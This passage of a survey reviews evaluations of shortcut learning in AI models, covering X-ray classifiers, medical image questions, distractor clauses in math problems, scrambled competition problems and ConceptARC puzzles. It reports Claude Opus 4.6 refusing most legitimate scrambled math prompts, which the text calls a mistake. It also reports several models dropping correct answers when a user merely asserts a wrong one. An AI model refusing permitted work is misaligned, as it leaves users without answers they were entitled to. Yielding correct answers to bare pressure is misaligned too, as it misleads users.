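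To test whether models exploited this information, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia. With equal rates at both hospitals, AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on X-rays from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers set the strength of the cue themselves and the models' scores changed with it. The size of the drop is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

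Systems built to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays had similar problems. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that recent systems that seemed accurate relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed when tested in new hospitals. The way researchers collected data made this likely. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published papers took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a classifier could do well by telling adults from children.

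Testing at a new site exposes only cues that change from one site to another. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier that looks for tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on outside data is not enough.

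Inspecting features, often with a heatmap that marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the output, can reveal some of the cues that testing at a new site would miss. Zech and colleagues found the metal token this way. But a reassuring heatmap is weak evidence that a model uses no shortcuts. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but further tests showed that the dataset was biased.

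A heatmap shows which part of an image a classifier relies on, but not which cue it uses there. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports checking X-ray datasets with "shortcut detectives", networks that each detect a specific cue. If such a network can separate COVID-19 X-rays from the rest, the dataset contains that cue. Detectives for image sharpness and contrast succeeded on COVIDx, an early public dataset, but failed on three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. Sharpness and contrast affect the whole image, including the lungs, so a classifier that relied on them could still produce a sensible-looking heatmap.

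Zech and colleagues built their own classifiers for research, so their figures don't measure the accuracy of any product hospitals use. More recent audits have tested commercial models, but on exam questions rather than in clinics.

### Medical questions without the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested commercial models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short description of a patient with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. The researchers asked the questions first with the images and then without them.

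| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

These results undermine any claim that the JAMA score measures how well a model reads images. They don't show that the models answered improperly, because a doctor could also often guess a diagnosis from the patient's age, symptoms and history, and using them is part of medicine.

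Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 still answered 66 of them (37.7%) correctly without the image, while guessing among five options would average 35. Luck is very unlikely to explain that gap. GPT-4o got only 3.4% right because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the better response when the image is missing, so a very low score on this test can be a good sign.

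Later audits found the same pattern elsewhere. Across four leading models and six benchmarks in *MIRAGE* (2026), models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when they had no images, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end of the range. Figures of this kind overstate the problem somewhat, because guessing alone preserves some accuracy. If $g$ is the accuracy of guessing, a fairer measure of what survives is

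$$\frac{a_{\text{partial}} - g}{a_{\text{full}} - g},$$

where $a_{\text{partial}}$ and $a_{\text{full}}$ are the accuracies with partial and full input. On the 175 questions, GPT-5 kept 57% of its accuracy without the image, but only 38% of its advantage over guessing.

In *MedQA-MM*, the newest of these audits, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) combined six sets of medical image questions, 7,706 questions in all, and withheld different parts of them from a panel of open models. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the full question, 54.0% without the image, 43.8% with only the image and the answer options, and 29.7% with the options alone. They also trained a program to guess from the options, much as Hu and colleagues had done with RAVEN. It scored 57.8% on one of the six sets, MedThinkVQA, where random guessing would score 20%. The program was also given the name of the dataset each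 question came from, so its score may not be due to the options alone.

### Changing the options or swapping the image

A cue that helps models answer without the image may not matter when they have it. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options of their 175 questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without the image but rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with it. The researchers treat the fall as a sign that models rely on the position of the options and suggest that the rise may be random variation. The two changes are nearly the same size, so the fall could be largely random as well. Every model they tested did worse without the image after the shuffle, which is stronger evidence that models rely on position.

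Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. When all four wrong options came from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image dropped to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The right answer was still on the list, so GPT-5 could not simply have been recognising it and must have been using something about the original set of options. The question-writers may have chosen wrong options in a way that revealed the right one, as in RAVEN, or GPT-5 may have memorised the whole set from its training data. With the image, the unrelated options were easy to rule out, and accuracy rose to 90.9%.

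In another experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a formerly wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the models relied on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have kept giving its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have been using the new image on about half the questions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

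Wang and colleagues went further by removing one suspected cue at a time, leaving the image in place. In 306 questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. They had GPT-5.4 make minimal edits to remove this difference, then ran each model 20 times on both versions. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions more confusing, the extra errors should have spread over all the wrong options. The edits may still have made some wrong options more plausible medically, so the effect of length may be smaller than 6.6 points.

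The same study shows that removing cues is a better test of whether models rely on them than counting them. The researchers found arrows, circles and other added marks on 4,970 of 13,940 images. When they erased such marks from 200 questions, some models lost 3 to 4 points of accuracy. Other models' explanations often mentioned the marks, but erasing them lowered those models' accuracy very little.

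### Repairing a medical benchmark

Wang and colleagues assembled MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions that they had filtered or repaired to weaken the shortcuts. Models got 5.2% right without the image and 12.3% with only the options. The researchers call the set "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free", but even this may overstate how much the shortcuts were weakened. Guessing would score about 20% on MedThinkVQA, one of the three sources of the questions. The much lower score without the image suggests that the selection favoured questions whose wording leads these models to a wrong answer. Models that respond differently to the wording might do better without the image.

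Accuracy was also low with the full question (26.6%) and slightly higher when models saw only the image and the options (28.5%). In a sample of 70 wrong answers, the researchers attributed 36 to failures of vision or reasoning and 29 to faults in the question or its data. Choosing questions that models get wrong is effective at removing shortcuts, but it also collects questions that nobody could answer properly.

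## Experiments that add noise and irrelevant information

A controlled experiment adds something that should make no difference and measures the change in accuracy, whereas an audit searches for cues already in a dataset. Some of the clearest early results came from photographs. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known image classifiers on twelve kinds of degraded picture. People did better on nearly all of them, and the classifiers' mistakes became less like people's as the pictures got worse.

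Networks trained on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise did not become robust to uniform noise, or vice versa, even though both look like a bad television signal to a person. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount.

A network that passes a noise test may have learned to cope only with that particular noise, rather than to ignore irrelevant detail in general.

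### One sentence too many

Many experiments on language models start from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it because even the largest models of the time did badly on such simple problems. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18 a day.

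Every number in Janet's problem is needed to solve it. If most problems are like this, a solver could answer many of them by finding a sensible way to combine all the numbers, without working out which ones are relevant. Adding an irrelevant number would expose a solver that relies on this shortcut.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. Claire is therefore 18 and Jessica is 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. Jessica is still 24. (Anyone who does the extra sum will find that the father was 14 when Claire was born, so the sentence is irrelevant but also rather odd.)

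The researchers generated the irrelevant sentences from templates, which let them vary the topic, the person and the number separately. A problem about fairground tickets might gain a sentence about how far Jeanne's neighbour rides to the bus station, or about somebody's shoe size. Making the numbers much larger had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy did depend on whether the added sentence shared words with the original problem.

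The models were OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3.5. Of the problems they could originally solve, they solved at most 18% consistently, whatever sentence was added. This score sounds worse than it is, because a problem counts as solved only if the model gets every version right. The full set has about 580 versions of each problem, and a solver that independently got each version right 96% of the time would make at least one mistake in just 40 of them about four times in five.

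In the same study, when a model made 20 attempts at each altered problem, at least one attempt was right for 99.7% of the problems. Accuracy also rose when the prompt included an instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, or a worked example with an irrelevant sentence in it. The models could evidently do the arithmetic, and part of their trouble was treating every sentence as relevant. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems.

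### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made a wider range of changes. They turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with slots for the names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, from small open models with 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers).

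Changing only the names had a fairly small effect. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more, and changing both lowered it further. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added clauses that required extra steps, although that change makes a problem harder for anyone.

GSM-NoOp, the best-known part of the study, adds a clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. It is named after the programmers' term for an instruction that does nothing. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%, and it fell substantially for all the leading models. Worked examples did not fix this, even when they were versions of the same question or contained similar irrelevant clauses.

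In Shi and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a single worked example with an irrelevant sentence had helped. The results may differ because a sentence about a neighbour's bicycle ride is easier to dismiss than a clause written to look relevant.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated steps from their training data. Some of the evidence for this is much weaker than the rest.

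### Which of the drops are real

Scores varied between versions of the same questions. The researchers divided the new problems into 50 sets of 100, with one version of each question in each set. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher.

Chance alone could produce a spread that wide. If a model has probability $p$ of getting each question right, its score on $n$ questions has a standard deviation of

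$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.85$ and $n = 100$, the standard deviation is 3.6 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores are on average about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 16 points. The true figure would be somewhat smaller because some questions are easier than others, but a model that made random errors on 15% of questions could easily show a spread of 12 points. We therefore learn little from the variation that we did not already know from the accuracy of 85%.

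The evidence is stronger that models do worse on the new versions than on the original questions. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the originals than they typically did on the new versions. If each model were equally likely to do better on either, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 tries. But that calculation assumes the models' results are independent, and all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to be a little easier, nearly every model would have done better on them.

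Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect contamination, and the differences between models give this some support. Accuracy barely fell for Llama3-8b and GPT-4o but fell more for Gemma2-9B and the Phi models. If the original questions were simply easier, Llama3-8b's accuracy should have fallen more too. However, with only 100 original questions, a drop of three or four points for any one model could be due to chance.

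Changing the numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* that when a model then fails, it is unclear whether its reasoning or its calculation went wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the numbers close to the original ranges, and they report that the models' arithmetic stayed accurate on those numbers.

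None of this explains a drop of 65% from one added clause. A more serious objection to GSM-NoOp, which Golikov and colleagues also raise about experiments of this type, is that added information can make a problem ambiguous. In an invented example, a grocer picks 40 apples and sells them at $1 each, and five of the apples are bruised. How much does she earn? The designer of the problem might intend $40, but someone who answers $35 has assumed that nobody buys bruised apples. That assumption is reasonable, especially since word problems rarely include irrelevant details. If the clause had said that five of the apples were green, there would be no good reason to subtract them.

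A NoOp score therefore depends on how many clauses are like the bruised apples and how many like the green ones. Outsiders can't count them because Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the set.

### Length, numbers or meaning

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, built their own version of GSM-NoOp. For each template, they had Claude Opus 4.7 suggest three clauses and chose one by hand. The chosen clause had to leave the answer unchanged but be plausible enough to distract.

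An added clause also makes a problem longer and usually introduces a new number, so the researchers made two kinds of filler about as long as the NoOp clause. One used the same numbers in a neutral description, and the other contained no digits. Another version added a relevant clause that required one more step. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost when it wrote out its working.

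| Model | Filler without digits | Filler with the same numbers | Relevant clause, one more step | NoOp clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 17.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 15.6 |

Of the 17 points Llama lost, about one is due to the extra length and about four to the extra numbers. The other 12 depend on what the clause seems to mean. All three models also lost far more from a clause they should have ignored than from one that required extra work.

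These results are evidence that the models don't rely on the simplest shortcut, using every number in the problem. A solver that did this would fail about as often on filler with numbers as on the NoOp clauses. The models mostly ignored numbers in neutral descriptions, but made errors when a clause suggested a way to use them.

Ambiguity could still explain part of the remaining 12 points. Qu and Gomes chose clauses that were plausible enough to distract, so they may have favoured some that a sensible reader would act on. Giving the same problems to people would show how much ambiguity contributes.

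The researchers also looked for where in the model a NoOp clause disrupts the reasoning. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers argue that the model first strips away the story, then selects the operations, then fills in the numbers and finally calculates. They took pairs of problems in which the model had solved the filler version but failed the NoOp version. At a chosen layer, they copied the model's internal representation of the filler question into its run on the NoOp question and let the run continue.

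Copying it at any layer up to the 22nd made the right answer as likely as it had been with the filler. By layer 36, copying had only a tenth of that effect, because the model had already drawn its plan from the question. Separate experiments on ordinary problems had found that the model chooses its operations in the same range of layers. The clause therefore seems to corrupt the plan before the model fills in the numbers.

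Within this band, Qu and Gomes identified 134 attention heads (components that move information from one part of the text to another) that pushed against using the distractor. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the NoOp failures. Doubling a similar number of randomly chosen heads from other layers corrected 19%, so some of the failures must have been so marginal that almost any disturbance could correct them. Doubling a group of heads that had pushed towards using the distractor corrected 33%. The experiment is good evidence that these layers matter, but it doesn't neatly divide the heads into helpful and harmful ones.

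This evidence counts against the idea that such models only match patterns from their training data. Llama forms something like a plan, which is usually right until a misleading clause disrupts it. However, all three models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

### Kinds of distractor

*†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Dipta and Kar, 2026) compared three kinds of distractor in Bangla word problems. Suppose Rina has 18 mangoes and gives away 10, and the question is how many she has left. The added information might be about another person (her brother has 12 mangoes), an unrelated property (each mango weighs 200 grams) or a plan that wasn't carried out (she planned to buy five more but didn't).

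Irrelevant facts about another person caused the most errors. Error rates ranged from 46% to 94% across groups of models, compared with 24% to 81% for unrelated properties and 27% to 86% for events that had no effect. This is evidence that the errors don't come from ambiguity, because a sensible reader wouldn't think the brother's mangoes affect how many Rina has left. GPT-4.1 and a native Bangla speaker also checked that each addition left the answer unchanged, though 3,685 problems is a lot for one human reviewer.

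The tests covered standard models and reasoning models. The results below come from the larger of the study's two problem sets. Tokens are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with distractors | Tokens written, original | Tokens written, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.7% | 13.0% | 336 | 710 |
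| Gemma 3 12B | 72.3% | 48.7% | 518 | 612 |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning) | 78.2% | 63.1% | 1,767 | 3,522 |
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning) | 81.1% | 66.9% | 1,802 | 3,534 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained with †DAGGER | 78.8% | 66.8% | 237 | 356 |

The reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points across the two problem sets, while some standard models lost 30 or 40. The reasoning models wrote about five times as much text as the standard models, and their output nearly doubled when the distractors were present. The researchers capped this output at 7,168 tokens, so some of the failures may be answers that were cut off. The reasoning models also come from a newer generation than the other Qwen models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the newer generation from that of training to reason at length.

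A small drop in accuracy can be misleading when a model's starting accuracy is low. Qwen 2.5 7B lost only 3.2 percentage points on the smaller problem set, where it started at 26.4%, but lost 18.1 points on the larger set, where it started at 53.9%. (The paper's text attributes the 3.2-point drop to LLaMA 3 8B, but its table lists it under Qwen 2.5 7B.)

†DAGGER itself is a remedy that takes less computation. Al Nazi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to write each problem as a graph of quantities and operations and to mark each quantity as relevant or not. A program then calculates the answer from the relevant part. Although its training problems had no added distractors, the 12-billion-parameter model lost about as little accuracy to distractors as the reasoning models did, and it wrote about a tenth as much text. A version trained without the relevance marks scored 5 points lower on the larger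 set with distractors, but only 0.6 points lower on the original problems.

The marks probably help for the same reason that Shi and colleagues' instruction did. Asking a model to label each quantity as relevant or irrelevant implies that some may be irrelevant. The graph is a good way to make a model's calculations more reliable, but a model's score with it doesn't show whether the model would have identified the distractor unprompted.

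Training on distractors can also help. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems in which they controlled the exact amount of irrelevant information. Models trained with strong distractors improved both on problems like those in their training data and on problems outside that range, which is more encouraging than the 2018 result for image noise. In their tests, distractors affected the models' arithmetic as well as their choice of steps, so irrelevant information probably does not cause errors only by corrupting the plan.

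### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov and colleagues tested more capable models on harder mathematics. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, and applied 13 changes to the text without altering the numbers, logic or answers.

Some of the changes were mild, such as inserting "not not" before a word or renaming terms and supplying a glossary. Others reversed the order of sentences, words or letters. In three versions, the researchers interleaved the problem with an irrelevant one, line by line, word by word or letter by letter. In another four, they laid the text out in a grid, for instance running along the first row and back along the second. The prompt told the model exactly how to undo each change, except in the "not not" version, which needed no explanation.

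GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it refused the great majority of prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and the scoring counted refusals as failures. Golikov and colleagues attribute the drop to these refusals rather than to faulty reasoning. They hypothesize that Claude's safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to bypass its restrictions.

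The 52% is therefore a fair measure of how often the changes would have left a user without a correct answer, but it is nearly useless as a measure of mathematical ability. Scoring only the prompts that Claude answered wouldn't fully fix this, because it refused mostly on one type of change and the prompts it did answer may have been easier. It would be better to find a wording that Claude accepts and repeat the comparison. GPT-4o was right to refuse medical questions when the image was missing. Claude had all the information it needed, so refusing was a mistake, but the refusals don't show whether it could have solved the problems.

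On the 2024 problems, Gemini's score still fell from 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid to 65% when it snaked down and up the columns.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 53% on average and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. Changes that broke words into separate letters caused most of the losses. A model normally reads a common word as one or two tokens, and scattering its letters forces the model to handle many unfamiliar pieces. Qwen3 got none of the problems right when the researchers interleaved two problems letter by letter.

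Decoding adds a heavy demand to the task, and a model that can't reassemble the question has no chance to show whether it can do the mathematics. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on problems arranged around the edge of a rectangle and got none right. The limit was 32,000 tokens, so many of its attempts were probably cut off. Golikov and colleagues describe decoding as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but most people would find it tedious to separate two competition problems letter by letter.

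To remove the decoding, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The earlier problems and the model's own work on them served as irrelevant context. All the open models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem, while the commercial models were less affected. In the open models whose attention the researchers measured, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and later layers still went to the earlier problems.

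Golikov and colleagues attribute the errors to this stray attention. That is plausible, but they only measured the attention, whereas Qu and Gomes altered the attention heads they studied. A model might attend to earlier problems without making more errors as a result.

Unlike GSM-Symbolic, the scrambling test keeps each problem's original answer, so a model trained on an AIME problem could decode enough of the text to recognise it and recall the answer. GPT-5.4's small drop in accuracy shows that it can read scrambled text, but it doesn't rule out contamination.

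### Visual noise in 2026

Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, tested a much newer set of models on noisy images. They wrote a program that draws scenes such as stacks of blocks, gear trains and folded paper, and computes the right answers from the coordinates used to draw them. In September 2026 they added grain to 680 of these images at three strengths and asked ten commercially hosted models five questions about each. At the strongest setting, the random shift in a pixel's brightness had a standard deviation of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255. The researchers inspected a sample from each type of scene and judged that a person could still read it.

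Even the strongest grain had little effect. Claude Opus 5 lost the most, falling from 62.4% to 56.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol lost about one point and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1 points. Without grain, the ten models ranged from 38.7% to 64.1%, so the choice of model affected the score far more than the noise did.

Some of the small drops are weak evidence of robustness. On the researchers' full test, always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score about 34%. A model called Inkling fell from 38.7% to 34.4%. That is only 4.3 points, but it is nearly all of Inkling's lead over that strategy. Opus 5 lost more points but kept almost four-fifths of its lead. The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash is convincing because it started far above 34% and did not fall much.

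The researchers also set reasoning effort to "none" or "low" for nine of the ten models, and the other had no such setting. More reasoning might change both the accuracy on clean images and the effect of the grain.

Challenging a model's earlier answer had a far greater effect. The researchers showed each model its answer and, when it was right, either asserted a wrong one, with or without a reason, or simply expressed doubt. Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned 6% of its right answers, Opus 5 abandoned 36% and Inkling abandoned 73%, after subtracting the changes that models made when nobody challenged them.

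A bare assertion is a distractor in the sense that it adds no information about the picture, but deferring to it can be reasonable because the person asking may know better. When the researchers challenged wrong answers by supplying the right one, models often accepted the correction. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often, so some of its steadiness may come from a tendency to keep its answers whether they are right or wrong. Grok 4.6 struck a better balance. It abandoned 11% of its right answers but accepted correction nearly twice as often as Gemini.

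Qu and Gomes found a similar contrast in text, where neutral filler did little harm but adding a suggestive clause greatly reduced performance. In both studies, meaningless noise harmed the models' performance less than information that pointed to a wrong answer.

### Which models still fail

Meaningless noise is now mainly a problem for open models, most clearly when letters are scrambled. The leading commercial models have narrower weaknesses, such as Claude Opus 4.6's refusals, Gemini 3.1 Pro's trouble with text in columns and Opus 5's modest sensitivity to grain.

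The effect of irrelevant clauses is harder to judge because the newest evidence comes from smaller or older models. The largest model Qu and Gomes tested was a 2024 model with 70 billion parameters, and Al Nazi and colleagues measured drops only for models with up to 12 billion. Larger reasoning models may well do better, but none of these studies tested a leading 2026 model on NoOp clauses.

GPT-5.4's success with interleaved problems does not fill this gap, because the prompt included a warning that the text contained two problems and an instruction to solve only the first. Users with real problems often don't know which details are irrelevant, so they can't warn the model. Shi and colleagues showed that a warning alone can raise accuracy, so passing with a warning is weaker evidence of robustness than passing without one.

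Even a model that passes unprompted may be using a shortcut. If it ignores the brother's mangoes, it is not just combining every number in the problem, but it might have learned to discard any sentence about a person the question doesn't name. That rule would fail if Rina had twice as many mangoes as her brother, because his count would then be needed. Testers could detect this shortcut by pairing each irrelevant sentence with a similar one that changes the answer.

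## Experiments that vary a concept in visual puzzles

Since 2022, Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute have used RAVEN and ARC puzzles to vary the concepts themselves, which the noise experiments left unchanged.

### Sameness and progression in new forms

Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, began with MRNet and SCL, two neural networks that did well on RAVEN. They trained both on 30,000 RAVEN problems and tested them on 10,000 more. Then they made new problems by hand around two concepts that RAVEN already contains, sameness and progression.

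In the easiest sameness problems, the figures don't change along a row. In others, only the colour stays the same, or only the number and shape of the objects. In one of the more abstract problems, every square contains a small shape inside a larger matching one. Both networks solved the sample problems with unchanging figures and with unchanging colour, but failed those with constant number and shape and with matching inner and outer shapes.

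The results for progression were similar. Both networks could solve puzzles in which a single polygon gained sides along the row, but not puzzles in which the number of objects increased. MRNet also failed when several polygons scattered around the square gained sides together.

Odouard and Mitchell ran a smaller test on ARC-Kaggle2, their name for the program that came second in a 2020 ARC competition on the website Kaggle. The table gives all the results.

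| Program | Original test set | Concept varied | New problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | Sameness | 210 | 49% |
| MRNet | 73% | Progression | 80 | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | Sameness | 210 | 62% |
| SCL | 89% | Progression | 80 | 68% |
| ARC-Kaggle2 | 19% | Top and bottom | 14 | 29% |
| ARC-Kaggle2 | 19% | Boundary | 12 | 8% |

SCL scored 89% on RAVEN, above college students' average of 84%, so anyone who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that it had mastered these concepts. The drops of 21 to 29 points are too large to be due to chance. The majority-vote shortcut can't explain the high scores on RAVEN either, because both networks rate each answer choice separately and so can't tell which shape or shade is most common.

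But the networks still did far better than the 12.5% expected from guessing, so some of what they had learned carried over to the new forms. The size of the drops is also uncertain, because the RAVEN scores cover every kind of pattern in that corpus, not just sameness and progression. Odouard and Mitchell believed people would find the new problems fairly easy but didn't test any people.

ARC-Kaggle2 solved only one of the 12 boundary tasks, but this could be due to chance, since a program with a 19% chance of solving each task would solve one or none about 30% of the time. Odouard and Mitchell offer these figures only to illustrate the method.

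A more telling test used 12 variations of a task that ARC-Kaggle2 had already solved, in which all the objects move to a red boundary. In one variation, the solver must pick out the stripe that touches a blue boundary, and in another, it must move each object to the nearer side of the grid. ARC-Kaggle2 failed 11 of the 12, and its design helps explain why. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) explain in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that the program searches through combinations of 50 hand-written grid operations for a sequence that turns every example input into its output. A sequence that slides objects to a red line can work without any general concept of a boundary.

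### ConceptARC

The same 2023 paper introduced ConceptARC, a much larger set of variations covering 16 concepts, such as "Inside and Outside", "Count" and "Order". Each concept has ten tasks with three test inputs each, for a total of 480 test inputs. The designers wrote every task by hand and tried to make the tasks easy for people.

Three of the tasks show how the concept of sameness can become more abstract:

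1. The input contains several objects, and the output keeps only those with the same shape. The solver has to compare outlines.
2. The output keeps only the lines that run in the same direction. The solver now has to compare a single property of the lines.
3. A grey line divides the grid into two halves. If the halves are identical, the output contains both, and otherwise it contains only the left half. The solver has to compare whole scenes instead of objects, and the result decides which of two things to do.

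A program that had learned to delete the odd shape out would solve the first task but fail the third.

ConceptARC has a few ambiguous tasks and a few that a program can solve by copying the input. Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledge both faults, but argue that a program is unlikely to solve most of a concept's ten tasks using shortcuts. This is the main advantage of grouping tasks by concept, since a shortcut that works on one task usually doesn't work on another.

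People solved 91% of the test inputs. The program that had won the Kaggle competition solved 52%, the runner-up 28%, and GPT-4 between 19% and 25%, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its answers. All of them had three guesses at each input.

The two Kaggle programs had scored 21% and 19% on the original ARC tasks. Those tasks were too hard to reveal a real difference between the programs, but ConceptARC's easier tasks revealed it.

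People's mistakes were often near misses. In one task, which required copying an object into a blue rectangle, a participant put the copy in the right place but deleted the original. The participant had evidently understood the idea of copying, while the winning program's answer to the same input showed no sign of understanding it.

### How good the human scores are

The 91% comes from 415 people, after the researchers excluded 67 others. Of those excluded, 55 gave empty or nonsensical explanations of their answers, and 12 failed at least two very easy tasks used as attention checks. These exclusions are reasonable if the aim is to measure what people can do when they try. But they slightly favor people in the comparison, because nobody excluded similarly poor runs by the models.

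In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) rescored the human data counting only first attempts, which lowered human accuracy from 91% to 73%. Comparing a model's single attempt with the 91% figure therefore overstates human accuracy by 18 points.

Each participant also saw only one of a task's three test inputs, so there is no human figure for all-variants accuracy (how often one person would solve all three).

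### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

GPT-4's first score was low partly because the prompt included little instruction beyond completing the pattern. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) added proper instructions and a solved example in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, and the score rose to 33%. This was still far below human scores and below the score of the winning Kaggle program.

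Mitchell and colleagues also used the 48 easiest tasks, including those that had served as attention checks. People solved 95% of them. GPT-4 solved 69% when it received the grids as text, and GPT-4V, the version that accepted images, solved 25% at best, though it only had to describe its answer rather than draw it. Some of GPT-4V's wrong descriptions contained details from the solved example in the prompt, so the example may have contributed to those errors.

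Within two years, a reasoning model slightly outscored people's first attempts. Beger and colleagues gave three reasoning models the grids as text, with one attempt at each. OpenAI's o3 got 77% right, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 60%. However, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a stated rule that was wrong or wasn't the one the designers intended.

People had seen pictures, however, and when o3 was given pictures it scored at most 7% without running computer code and 29% with it. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and a model that does this will fail whether or not it has the concept. The image scores are therefore poor evidence of whether the models have the concepts. The text scores avoid that problem, but they come from a different task than the one people did.

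### A program that writes the puzzles

Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that a computer could generate interesting variations on a concept unless it understood the concept. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, got around this by building an understanding of the concepts into the generator by hand. They used the generator to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts.

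The generator builds a task from three parts. The layout determines what the input looks like, the selector picks out certain objects or regions, and the action changes them. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red dots inside and around it. If the selector picks the objects inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the task is about "Inside and Outside". If the selector instead picks the objects above a reference object, the same layout and action produce a task about "Above and Below".

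Each concept restricts which parts can go together. The restriction is mainly on the selector for eight concepts, including "Inside and Outside", and mainly on the action for the other eight, such as "Count" and "Copy". Since each finished task is a small program, it can generate as many examples of its rule as the researchers want. ConceptARC-100 gives the solver three examples and then ten test inputs.

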